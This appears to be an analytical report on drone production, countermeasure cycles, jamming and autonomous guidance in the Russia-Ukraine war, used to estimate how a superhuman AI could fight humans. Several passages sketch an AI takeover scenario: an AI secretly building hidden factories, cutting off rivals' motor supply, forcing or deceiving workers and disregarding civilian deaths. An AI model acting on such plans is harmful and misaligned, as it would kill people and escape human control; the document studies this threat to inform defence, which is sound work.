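Ukraine made nearly five million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Zelensky expects ten million in 2026. Ferguson's own figure is 10,000 to 20,000 a day, or 3.7 to 7.3 million a year, so Zelensky's total assumes a further rise. These drones are mostly short-range models for the front. Ukraine also made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and was making over 1,500 a day by the turn of the year, according to UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily*. At that rate, it would make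 about 550,000 interceptors a year.

Russia's total output is harder to establish, but its launches give some idea of how many long-range drones it can use. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports 2,500 launches in one heavy week in May 2026. A full year at that rate would take about 130,000 drones, including decoys. If 60% of interceptors succeed, 1,500 interceptors a day could stop 900 drones, well above the 357 a day that Russia averaged that week. At February's rate of one kill for every 4.2 interceptor flights, they could stop only about 360, barely enough to match that average.

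Zelensky says Russia wants to launch 1,000 drones a day and that Ukraine would need 2,000 to 3,000 interceptors to stop them. According to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), he has also cited captured documents that show a Russian plan to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. The Shahed's price matters here because that budget would buy about 340,000 drones at $35,000 each but only 73,000 at $165,000, and jet engines presumably cost extra.

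Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. This wide range is weakly sourced, and most of the drones are civilian models. By comparison, the Pentagon plans for industry to make 300,000 military drones by 2027.

Drone factories in other countries also depend on China. It makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and has tightened export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. A Chinese state company also sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre, which Russia uses in its drones' airframes. If an AI controlled Chinese industry, it could cut off its enemies' supply of motors early in a war. If humans kept control of that industry, an AI with hidden factories would have to buy or steal magnets from a few suppliers that governments could watch.

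### How fast industry could grow

The Second World War shows how quickly people can mobilise industry. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, many of them in plants that had made cars a few years earlier. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares growth before and after several surges in demand. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from the growth rates.

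| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

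Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 16 million drones in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could reach 100–200 million a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. They call 300–500 million ambitious and a billion hard to reach. Drone production would respond faster than humanoid robot production because it can grow before anyone builds a large factory, as Ukrainian workshops showed. But the estimate covers drones in general, and armed drones also need warheads. The warheads for 200 million FPV drones would weigh 200,000 to 600,000 tonnes.

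Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI did. They work at the research nonprofit Forethought and call their paper a rough research note. In their first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. They estimate that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to a one-time gain of about tenfold.

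In the next stage robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. One way to estimate the speed is to compare the value of factories and machines with what they produce in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022,

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years.

The note has the fraction upside down and the figures in billions, but its answer of about two years is right. That would be the doubling time if all output went into new factories and machines. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. They assume running the plants day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour.

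They also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one. They trust this method less, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate on the "order of a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first three took three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and so on, until the number of robots became infinite after six years. Physical limits would prevent that. From the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, they guess that the time needed to double the number of robots might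 fall to days or weeks at best.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting rate from more detailed data. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Assuming production methods stay the same, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both assume that AI can do every physical job that production needs, which no AI can do yet.

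Both estimated doubling times are longer than the eight months American fighter production took to double. But a government can expand production of one product quickly by taking steel, workers and car plants from others, which is no longer possible once most of industry already makes weapons. The wartime figures are therefore a better guide to the first year or two of a war, while Binder's figures are a better guide to how much an automated economy could expand production afterwards.

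Mining could slow drone production. Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly affect growth. Davidson and Hadshar add that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. These are good arguments about the long run, but a shortage of one input can still stop a factory, even if that input is a small share of its costs. Magnets are a minor part of a drone's price, yet the usual motors don't work without them, and a new mine can take more than ten years to open. An AI could skip the permits and some of the surveying, but it would still need time to dig the mine.

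Machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of other machines, are a more immediate problem. Binder accepts that they would be in short supply and that today's economy has few autonomous robots. He expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Electricity would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year.

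Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task. That works in a peaceful economy, but in a war against humans those workers could strike or sabotage the plant, so the AI would need to force or deceive them.

### Which side production favours

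Yearly doubling makes little difference to a short war. An economy growing at that rate would expand by about 8% in 39 days, the length of Iran's campaign. Stockpiles would decide such a war, which favours an attacker that can choose the date and build up its drones beforehand.

In a longer war, the AI's initial share of industry matters more than its growth rate. Suppose an AI had secretly built up 0.1% of the world's industry, which would already make it a multi-billion-dollar manufacturer, and doubled it every year while human industry stood still. It would need ten years to match human industry, or more than five if its growth also accelerated after every three doublings, as above. Governments would have that time to notice its factories and bomb them. But the AI could be dangerous without matching all of human industry. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year with well under half a percent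 of the world's economy, though it relies on foreign money and Chinese parts.

After a capture, production favours humans if they survive the first weeks. The AI would have a large fleet but few factories, so it couldn't easily replace its losses, while the defenders could build new drones with different software. The defenders would need cheap interceptors and a supply of motors, since they couldn't rebuild their stock of Patriot missiles in time.

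This would reverse if people had already handed the newest factories over to an AI, which would then start with the larger output and could stop supplying everyone else. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and people with older factories and no comparable AI would fall further behind each year.

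## How fast each side adapts: the countermeasure cycle in Ukraine

A large stock of drones is worth much less once defenders learn to stop that kind of drone. The countermeasure cycle is the time from a new weapon's first use to a working countermeasure in the field, and from then to the next change in the weapon. Russia and Ukraine have gone through this cycle many times since 2022, so their war is the best guide to how fast people adapt and how much an AI could gain by thinking faster.

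### The steps

If Russia gives its one-way attack drones a new antenna, Ukrainian crews first have to *notice* that the drones no longer drift off course. Engineers *diagnose* the change, often by taking wreckage apart. They *design* a countermeasure, *test* it and find somebody to *manufacture* it. The army then has to *distribute* the equipment along a front of about 1,000 km and *train* people to use it. If the countermeasure works, Russian engineers notice that fewer drones are arriving and go through the same steps.

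It can be hard for the attacker to notice a new countermeasure, because a drone usually sends back no data when it crashes. In November 2023 a Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, was found with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem let Russian operators see where each drone lost contact, and so where the air defences were, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. It took 19 months, until June 2025, for almost all Gerans to carry a standard version, even though the parts were ordinary consumer electronics.

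Manufacture and distribution can be very quick. On 15 October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran whose satellite receiver dated from 8 October, so the drone had left the factory and reached Ukraine within a week. Ukraine's small workshops depend more on manual labour. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) reports that soldering one FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes, and quotes a soldier as saying his unit needed hundreds a week. Soldering 300 could take 225 hours, which would occupy nearly six people for a full working week. Bigger factories would be faster, but Russia would try to bomb them.

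Paperwork can take longer than the engineering. Ukrainian volunteers who invented a mobile drone repair workshop waited nine months for certification, even though they had written the criteria themselves, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Ukraine has since cut the time for introducing new systems from two years to 45 days, according to an estimate cited in Honcharuk's *Time Domain* (2026). CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* finds that approval and contracting times fell from years to months, or to weeks for drones.

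### How long the cycle takes

Published estimates range from hours to several months, largely because they measure different things. According to The Strategist, a battlefield technology was replaced by something newer after about seven months in 2022, three or four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025, though the article gives no source for these figures. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, estimated that new drones and new defences appeared every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical.

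Other estimates cover narrower changes. CSIS says Russia modifies the Geran in "weeks rather than years", and Matlack and colleagues also found that Ukrainian teams often responded to problems with FPV drones within weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that spent a long time perfecting a device for drones and found it obsolete within three months.

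Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, describes three cycles running at once, which could reconcile these numbers. A unit can change its tactics or make a quick repair within 6 to 24 hours. Engineers can improve the next batch of equipment in about six weeks. New components and platforms take about six months. Honcharuk chairs a drone company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading armies to pay for speed, but his three cycles fit the evidence fairly well.

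Countering one weapon quickly is also different from having a good overall defence. The British think tank RUSI calls Russia's defences against drones the most formidable on earth and says Russia has refined them over three years of war, according to Unmanned Airspace. Copying each other's innovations helps both armies keep up. According to CNAS, drones have not given a decisive advantage, partly because they use commercial parts, which let innovations spread quickly to the enemy.

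### Antennas against jammers

The first Shaheds relied heavily on satellite navigation, which is easy to jam because the signals are very weak when they arrive. Russia responded with antennas made of several small elements. Software combines the elements' signals so that the antenna picks up almost nothing from the direction of a jammer. An antenna with n elements can resist n − 1 sources of interference, so a four-element antenna can resist three and a 16-element antenna 15. The dates below come from CSIS.

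| When it appeared on Gerans | Antenna | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 |
| By January 2025 | Chinese, arranged in a circle | 8 |
| By March 2025 | Chinese, arranged in two rings | 16 |
| About June 2025 | Chinese, arranged in a square | 16 |
| By the end of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16 | 16 |

The long gap before January 2025 may partly reflect a design mistake. By March 2024 other Russian weapons carried an eight-element antenna, though CSIS is unsure whether Gerans did. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February to 97% in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributes the problem to the antenna, which apparently consisted of two four-element units side by side, and recommends arranging eight elements in a circle instead. A superhuman engineer might well have avoided this mistake, because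 the physics of antennas is well understood. Avoiding it could have saved Russia as much as ten months.

A Ukrainian team built the first versions of its Lima jammer in 2022 to protect against cruise missiles. When Russian glide bombs appeared with eight-channel antennas in early 2024, the team responded with "eight-fold jamming coverage", its leader told Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. In early 2025, upgraded Russian antennas made Ukraine's existing jammers ineffective, including the earlier Limas, according to *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*. By early 2026, a Ukrainian Air Force official was claiming that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks. If both accounts are right, jamming became effective again within about a year.

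Better ideas would have removed only some of the delays on either side. Lima's developers spent years and more than $2 million of their own money before sceptical officials gave them state contracts. In Russia, the Kometa antenna factory had a queue of three to five months in 2025. *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026) reports that by May 2026 even cheap decoys carried 12-element versions, which a Ukrainian specialist took as a sign that the factory had expanded. Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model* suggests that the contest will continue, at least until drones can navigate without satellites.

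### Jet drones and the new interceptors

Russia took much longer to add jet engines than to change antennas. It first used a jet-powered Shahed, made in Iran, in January 2024. About a year later, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was setting up its own production line. The resulting Geran-3 could fly at about 480 km/h, twice the top speed of the propeller version, but CSIS says the old airframe was too weak for the forces at that speed. Russian engineers had to redesign it and change the production lines. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 appeared in 2026. That September, Ukraine shot down 1,935 jet drones and 2,722 older Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026).

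Faster drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone can't explain such a large drop, because a drone flying at 500 km/h takes about 22 seconds to cover the 3 km that a drone flying at 180 km/h covers in a minute. In six seconds, the faster drone travels only about 830 metres, so the figure probably describes a bad case, in which the gunners also detect the drone late or it passes through only the edge of their range.

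Ukrainian firms responded with faster interceptors. Wild Hornets' STING S had downed its first targets and was moving towards mass production by 22 September. By October Ukraine was using three types of interceptor drone against jet drones, including one that flies at 600 km/h and another that flies at 700 km/h, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026).

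It isn't clear how much these interceptors contributed. In late October Ukraine's General Staff credited fighter aircraft with a large role and said gun teams were also succeeding with shoulder-fired missiles. *Ukraine's air defences shoot down nearly 60% of jet-powered "Geran-4" drones* reports that some new interceptors had brought down dozens of jet drones but were still in testing. The Polish outlet Defence24 thinks interceptor drones were probably behind the improvement, though it notes that Ukraine hasn't explained it (*Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones*, 2026). If the General Staff is right, much of Ukraine's first response relied on weapons it already had, which is usually faster than building new ones.

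### Interception rates before and after

Ukraine's air defence was improving before jet drones arrived in large numbers. The share of drones and missiles it claimed to stop rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 85.6% in February and about 90% in March, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase*. Online.ua's *March 2026. Ukrainian air defense shot down almost 6 thousand Russian drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 5,833 of 6,463 drones (90%) that month but only 102 of 138 missiles (74%). On 24 March Russia launched a record of almost 1,000 drones and Ukraine still claimed to stop 94.6% of the day's targets, so an attack of that size probably did not bring the defence near saturation.

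The jet drones reversed part of this gain. Ukraine stopped nearly 60% of Geran-4s over the three months to late October, compared with about 95% of ordinary Shaheds earlier, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Ukraine did much better in individual raids. Valerii Romanenko, a researcher at Ukraine's State Aviation Museum, said in October that air defences had stopped 38 of 46 jet drones (82%) in one night. He called it a record, but the Air Force had reported 84% on 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).

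Later results were mostly a little lower. Ukraine stopped 58 of 74 jet-powered drones on the night of 13 October, according to UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones* (2026). It stopped 56 of 74 on 3 November. On the night of 24 November it stopped 45 of 64, according to UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones* (2026). Over the week of 22 to 28 November, which is a better guide than one night, Ukraine stopped 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones (77.4%) and 91% of other drones, according to the General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

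Ukraine stopped an average of 60% of jets from August to October. If it stopped about 78% in October, and the number of jets was similar each month, it stopped only about 50% in August and September. On those figures, Ukraine reversed more than half of the drop in its interception rate caused by the jets within a couple of months, but the rate seems to have levelled off in the high seventies.

Even after this recovery, the new drones left Russia better off. In March it launched about 1,460 drones a week, and about 140 got through. In the last full week of November it launched about 1,910, roughly 30% more, but the number that got through more than doubled, to about 325. Jet drones made up nearly 60% of the launches and nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

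All these rates come from Ukrainian officials or people using their figures, and Ukraine has reasons to make its defences look effective. The totals include decoys and drones that jamming threw off course, so a raid with more decoys could produce a different rate without any change in the defence. Ukrainian estimates also differ. The aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse puts the rate for conventional drones at 95–99% in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), well above the General Staff's 91%.

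### How much instant thought would save

Nobody has measured how much of the countermeasure cycle is spent thinking. If, for example, a 60-day cycle included 20 days of diagnosis and design, an AI that did both instantly would cut the cycle to 40 days. If it also halved the time for every other step, the cycle would fall to 20 days.

| Step | Human cycle, days | Instant thought | Other steps halved too |
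|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Diagnose | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Design | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Manufacture | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Distribute | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Train | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Instant thought makes the cycle 1.5 times as fast, and halving the other steps makes it three times as fast. More generally, if thinking takes up a share t of the cycle and the AI speeds it up by a factor of a, while speeding up everything else by a factor of b, then

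speed-up = 1 ÷ (t/a + (1 − t)/b).

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster processor speeds up a program. If thinking took up two-thirds of the cycle instead of one-third, instant thought would make the cycle three times as fast. Someone who expects an AI to adapt very quickly may therefore simply believe that most delays come from people not knowing what to do.

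The 14 days of manufacture would produce only a first batch, and replacing a whole fleet would take much longer. For example, after September 2024 Russia took about six months to raise its Shahed launches from about 130 a week to a peak of about 1,100, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*.

An AI could adapt faster than these estimates by skipping steps. A change made only in software needs no manufacture and almost no distribution, and it would need no training if the AI flew the drones itself. If the AI also thought instantly, only noticing and testing would remain, and the cycle would take 14 days instead of 60. Honcharuk reports that Ukraine already updates its drone software every two weeks, and The Cipher Brief describes Russian antennas that get software updates every few months. But software can't add elements to an antenna or strengthen an airframe, so software changes alone would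 not have given Russia the Geran-4.

Simulation could shorten testing. Halving the ten days of tests would cut the software-only cycle to nine days, making it between six and seven times as fast as the human one. A simulation might have shown Russia that two antennas side by side would perform badly, but it couldn't reveal the settings of a jammer nobody had yet encountered.

The AI could also develop many versions in parallel. Russia already does this on a small scale. Its two main Geran factories sometimes try different solutions to the same problem, and engineers drop those that fail. One Geran carried a Starlink satellite terminal in September 2024, but this never went into regular production. If an AI had four designs in progress, each taking 40 days but starting ten days apart, the defenders would face a new version every ten days. Each version would still be based on information 40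 days old, unless the AI had predicted what the defenders would do.

Comparing many versions in combat uses up drones. Suppose 10% of ordinary drones get through and a better version would raise this to 20%. The AI would need to launch about 200 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. Testing ten versions would take about 2,000 drones, slightly more than Russia launched in the last full week of November. An attacker with more drones could therefore learn faster. An AI could also learn more from each flight if the drone sent back video and radar readings before it was lost.

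### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software companies provide some of the best data on what happens when AI speeds up one part of a longer process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers' coding activity rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and finished releases by 30%. App stores gained more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

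Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code makes up for little of a shortage of human work. A simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

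With one unit each of code and human effort, output is 1. If the amount of code became infinite and human effort stayed the same, output would rise only to 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

The results support the idea that speeding up one step often does little for the whole process, but they are a poor guide to how fast an AI could redesign drones. They measure how much developers produced, not how long each product took. The bottleneck was also human, and a superhuman AI could review its own work. Even the human bottleneck was easing as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. But making drones involves factories, explosives and flight tests, which are unlikely to speed up as much as code review. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

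### What a faster cycle would do to a defence

Even a modest speed-up could matter if it let the AI change its drones before the defenders had caught up. Suppose the AI makes a new change every A days and the defenders need D days to answer each one. They have a working answer for a share

1 − D/A

of the time, or never if D is at least as large as A. Suppose also that the defence stops 90% of drones when it has an answer and 50% when it doesn't, and that the defenders need 30 days.

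| Days between changes | Time with a working answer | Average share stopped | Leakers per 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 70% | 300 |
| 40 | 25% | 60% | 400 |
| 20 | None | 50% | 500 |

A cycle three times as fast would let through two-thirds more drones. That would be a serious loss, but sending twice as many drones would do more damage, even if they never saturated the defence. The danger would be greater if the attacker's changes built up before the defender could counter them. A drone that was hard to jam, too fast for interceptors and able to dodge gunfire might escape several layers of defence at once, and the share of drones stopped could then fall well below 50%.

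The model also assumes that defenders can respond in 30 days, which Ukraine learned to do only after years of war and only for some weapons. An army that still needed two years to introduce new equipment would fall behind even if the AI changed its drones no faster than people do now.

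## Whether jamming stops drones that navigate and aim on their own

The contest between jammers and antennas matters only while drones depend on radio signals. A drone that could navigate and aim on its own would have no signal to jam. If a superhuman AI could build such drones in large numbers, armies would lose one of their cheapest defences. The AI would still have to solve the separate problem of getting its drones to work together.

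### How jamming and spoofing work

A piloted drone usually has two radio links. Commands travel to a receiver on the drone, and video travels back to a receiver near the pilot. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a link fails when the noise drowns out the signal. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so at the receiver

noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (distance to sender ÷ distance to jammer)².

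Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 250 m from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The noise reaches the drone 1,600 times as strong as the commands. If the radio hops among 100 channels, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them, but the noise is still 16 times as strong as the commands. A small jammer can therefore protect a single vehicle. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) describes portable Russian jammers with a radius of 200–300 m, and much larger ones that run off generators.

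A drone that loses its control link may hover, land, fly home or fall, depending on its settings. The VGI-9, a common Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has flown through the jamming.

A drone that loses satellite navigation can no longer determine its exact position, but it usually flies on and gradually strays off course. Spoofing replaces the real signals with slightly stronger fakes, so the receiver reports a wrong position. If the fakes make a drone appear to be 10 km east of its route, the autopilot will turn west, away from the route. Spoofers have to match the format and timing of the real signals, and a drone can detect a sudden jump in its reported position by checking it against its motion sensors.

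Jammers can also disrupt their own side's drones, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian jammers frequently do. An AI whose drones needed no radio could jam every frequency, including those that human pilots use to steer interceptor drones, without disrupting its own drones.

### Finding the way without satellites

Inertial navigation measures a drone's acceleration and rotation and adds them up to estimate where it has gone. Nobody can jam it, but small errors accumulate. If the sensor is wrong by a constant amount b, then after a short time t

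position error ≈ ½ × b × t².

A cheap accelerometer might be wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. A drone relying on it alone to navigate would be 18 m off after a minute and several kilometres off after 20 minutes, the time a propeller drone needs to cross the 60 km strip of jammers along Russia's border. With an error that large, the drone would miss a transformer but could still hit a large city. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more.

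Cameras can correct the drift. Some Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, and an on-board computer compares the camera's images with stored satellite images and terrain data. At night this needs an infrared camera. Fog and low cloud can hide the ground, while snow and open water give the software little to match. An attacker can wait for better weather, so these weaknesses are more likely to delay a raid than prevent it.

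A drone can also navigate by tracking features on the ground from one video frame to the next. This works without a map, though the position estimate still drifts. The American firm Skydio could at first do this only below 30 m, because its drones' cameras couldn't pick out enough detail from higher up. It later raised the limit to 300 m.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 km on its own could develop a fault and endanger friendly troops or civilians. This risk gives a human army a good reason to keep an operator involved, but it would matter much less to an AI that didn't mind killing civilians.

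### Aiming without a pilot

The pilot normally marks the target on the video before terminal guidance takes over. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs $50–100. In combat, this kind of software can lock on from about 1 km away, while a portable jammer covers only 200–300 m, so cutting the link over the last stretch achieves little.

Jammers further forward can still stop a pilot from flying the drone that close. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russia placed some jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets, which the head of a Ukrainian drone company said made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. A drone that navigated by camera and found its own targets would not need that connection.

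Interviews by CSIS provide the best-known hit rates for FPV drones. The last column is calculated from them.

| Who steers | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Software on the final approach | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The software makes each drone about five to eight times as effective as one flown by a typical pilot, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as effective as one flown by a skilled pilot. The second comparison is better for an AI that could already fly drones very well by remote control.

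These figures come from Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not controlled trials, and some of those manufacturers sell the software. They also don't measure jamming alone. Poor flying probably explains many of the failures, since skilled pilots face the same jammers as other pilots but succeed at least twice as often. There are no reliable public data on the share of drones lost to jamming. The nearest figure is the Ukrainian claim that electronic warfare stopped nearly half of the Gerans on some nights, but that involved disrupting satellite navigation rather than pilots' links to their drones.

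Other evidence suggests the software is less reliable. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years told journalists that it was still "raw". He said FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 m and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

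The software also depends on its training images. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that pictures from high-flying reconnaissance drones may not suit a low-flying FPV drone, and that the type of camera matters too. An AI that kept redesigning its drones might have to keep collecting new images, unless it could simulate them well enough.

### Fibre-optic cable

In 2024 Russia began using drones that unroll a thin glass fibre behind them, according to a timeline from Euromaidan Press. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so radio jammers can't block them. The fibre adds weight, can snag or snap, and limits how far the drone can fly. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that reels of fibre up to 100 km long are on sale in Russia.

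Fibre has also become expensive. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the price has risen from about $4 per kilometre to nearly $30. A 30 km cable can cost nearly $1,000, as much as the drone itself. At the same price per kilometre, a 100 km reel would cost about $3,000.

Even so, cable drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, compared with about a fifth before, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The guidance module costs about a tenth as much as a 30 km cable, so it would be hard to explain why soldiers choose the cable if the module reliably delivered hit rates of 70–80%. Their choice suggests that jamming still stops many radio-controlled drones and that soldiers don't yet trust software to replace the link. The cable also gives the pilot a clear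 picture until impact.

Estimates of the total number of cable drones are unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* puts Russian and Ukrainian output at about 50,000 a month. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expects drones to need 146 million km of fibre in 2026. Together, these figures imply more than 240 km of cable per drone, so at least one of them is badly wrong or out of date.

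Cable would be less useful to an AI in a distant data centre, because it connects the drone only to its launch point. The AI would need another link from there, or enough computing power nearby to run a copy of itself.

### How widely armies use autonomy

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year.

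Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. If they started at 0.5% of all strikes, they would now be 5%, though the real starting point could be quite different. The ministry has also held large trials in which each drone had to fly 2 km and pick out a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away. The manufacturer had said FPV cameras couldn't manage that distance.

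People still choose most targets. For example, the software on the Kolibri, a Ukrainian FPV drone, highlights possible targets but attacks only after the operator confirms (UA.News, *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*). *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides were using AI-powered drones in October 2026, and that Zelensky warned AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year. The 2025 finding is therefore out of date for guidance on the final approach, but it probably still holds for drones that operate entirely on their own.

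### Protecting one drone and coordinating many

Jamming might stop an autonomous swarm even if it can't stop a single autonomous drone from reaching its target. The drones in a swarm also have to work together, and that normally takes communication.

The jamming formula suggests that a swarm's link to a distant headquarters would fail first, because the signal comes from so far away. Links between neighbouring drones are much harder to jam. If two drones are 50 m apart, a jammer 5 km away needs 10,000 times their transmitting power to match their signal, while a jammer 200 m away needs only 16 times as much. Defenders could therefore cut a swarm off from its headquarters at long range, but might not be able to jam the links between its drones until they were very close.

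Jamming the drones' link to headquarters would still weaken the AI's attack a lot. Ukrainian firms run small models on cheap chips because a disposable drone can't carry much computing power, and a superhuman AI presumably wouldn't fit on one either. A swarm that lost its link would still have the superhuman AI's plan, but would have only ordinary software to change it. The army Amodei imagines, in which a stronger AI coordinates the local ones, would lose that coordination.

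A good plan agreed before launch can replace much of the communication. Clocks on board let drones arrive together, which earlier calculations showed to be valuable, without exchanging a word. Suppose 100 drones attack 50 targets, two drones to each, and the defence stops 70% of them at random. Without links, the chance that at least one drone reaches a given target is

1 − 0.7² = 51%,

so the attack hits about 25 targets. With perfect links, the 30 surviving drones could divide the targets among themselves and hit 30, or 18% more. Jamming costs this attack little. It would cost much more if the targets could move, since the plan would send drones to places they had left.

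Drones could also communicate by laser. *Drone Wars Endgame* proposes this because a jammer can't easily interfere with a narrow beam pointed at a single receiver. But both drones have to keep their lasers pointed at each other in flight, and a beam that spreads by a thousandth of its length is only a metre wide at 1 km. Cloud, smoke and hills also block the beam.

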